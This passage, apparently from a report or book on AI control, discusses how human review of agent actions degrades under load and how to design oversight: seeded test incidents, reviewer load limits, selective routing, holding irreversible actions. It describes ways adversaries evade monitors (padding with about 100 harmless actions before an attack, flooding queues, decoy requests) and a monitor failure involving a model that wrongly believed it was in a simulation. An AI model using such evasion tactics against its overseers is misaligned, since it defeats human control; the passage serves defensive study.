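Seeded tests measure what reviewers miss. The operator puts artificial incidents into the queue without telling reviewers which they are, then counts how many the reviewers catch. Reid and colleagues also suggest using past cases. Experts judge each case with plenty of time, and the operator then compares the experts' verdicts with those reviewers reach under their normal load. The difference shows how much the load reduces reviewers' accuracy.

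A small test gives only a rough estimate of how many incidents reviewers catch. If they catch 45 of 50 seeded incidents, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 97%. Reviewing 50 seeded incidents takes about four hours. The operator should seed some of them on busy days, because a team that catches 90% on a quiet day may do much worse during a flood. Some should enter before the monitor, or the test will miss incidents that the monitor never passes on to reviewers.

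A seeded test can show only how well reviewers catch the kinds of incident its designers thought of. It would have given no warning of the mistake Anthropic's monitors made about Claude Mythos 5 unless someone had included a case in which a model wrongly believed it was in a simulation.

### Limiting the load

Reid and colleagues recommend a maximum load for each reviewer. When the queue exceeds it, the system slows down, pauses low-priority agents or calls in more reviewers. If two people handle 12 alerts an hour each and each agent raises four to six, they can keep up with four to six agents. The operator of a 20-agent system would have to pause the other 14 to 16 or find more reviewers.

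The operator can also send fewer routine actions to human reviewers. When Turan set the simulated guard to send them 26% of routine actions instead of 88%, the attack failed until the adversary had sent about 100 harmless actions. At 110 it succeeded 10% of the time, and by about 250 its success rate had reached its maximum of around 80%. The lower setting therefore delays a successful attack but doesn't prevent it. It also lets a larger number of dangerous actions through without human review, so it works only if the guard still detects the real attack.

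*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) supports this kind of selection. If people review every action in equal depth, then as the number of agents grows, reviewers eventually start to skim, the queue stalls, or the team weakens the checks. The book cites a 2025 experiment on covert misbehaviour in which sending selected cases to people raised detection by about 15% compared with blanket oversight, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

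*Flow-by-Flow* presents deciding what enters the queue as a dilemma, because AI can make the same mistakes that the review is meant to catch, while people use up the time that the limit is meant to save. Limiting the number of alerts from each source avoids judging their content. A company can easily enforce this on its own agents, but on a public service it again depends on recognising which accounts belong together.

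Pausing everything in response to a surge would give an adversary an easy way to shut the system down. Slowing only the sources that caused the surge is safer, although an honest customer with an unusual workload may then have to wait.

### Holding risky actions

An operator can also hold a risky action until someone has reviewed it, as banks do with unusual payments. A full queue then delays the attack instead of letting it through. In the example with 10,009 alerts and 1,009 reviews a day, the last request would wait about ten days, and nearly all the delayed requests would be harmless.

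An adversary may want the delay itself. Someone trying to harm a company may be content to hold up its payments, and an intruder benefits if an agent has to wait ten days to install a security fix. Separate queues for different customers and tasks would keep a flood in one from delaying the rest. Urgent security fixes could have their own queue.

The operator can shorten the wait by holding only irreversible actions for review. If these make up a tenth of the queue, about 1,001 requests remain, which the team can review in a day. Other actions can go ahead if reviewers have the authority and technical means to reverse them later. An adversary could still request irreversible actions as decoys, but an agent or account that requests many of them should attract attention.

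Reviewers under pressure may clear the queue by approving everything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness, but the testers' results suggest that much of this approval is habit. By contrast, Hyrax reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before it starts work. They may often do so because they want a different solution, not because they see a danger, but they evidently read the plans. Asking for approval of one plan instead of 50 commands also gives an adversary fewer requests among which to hide a harmful one. The system then has to check that the agent keeps to the plan, and hold any risky action outside it.
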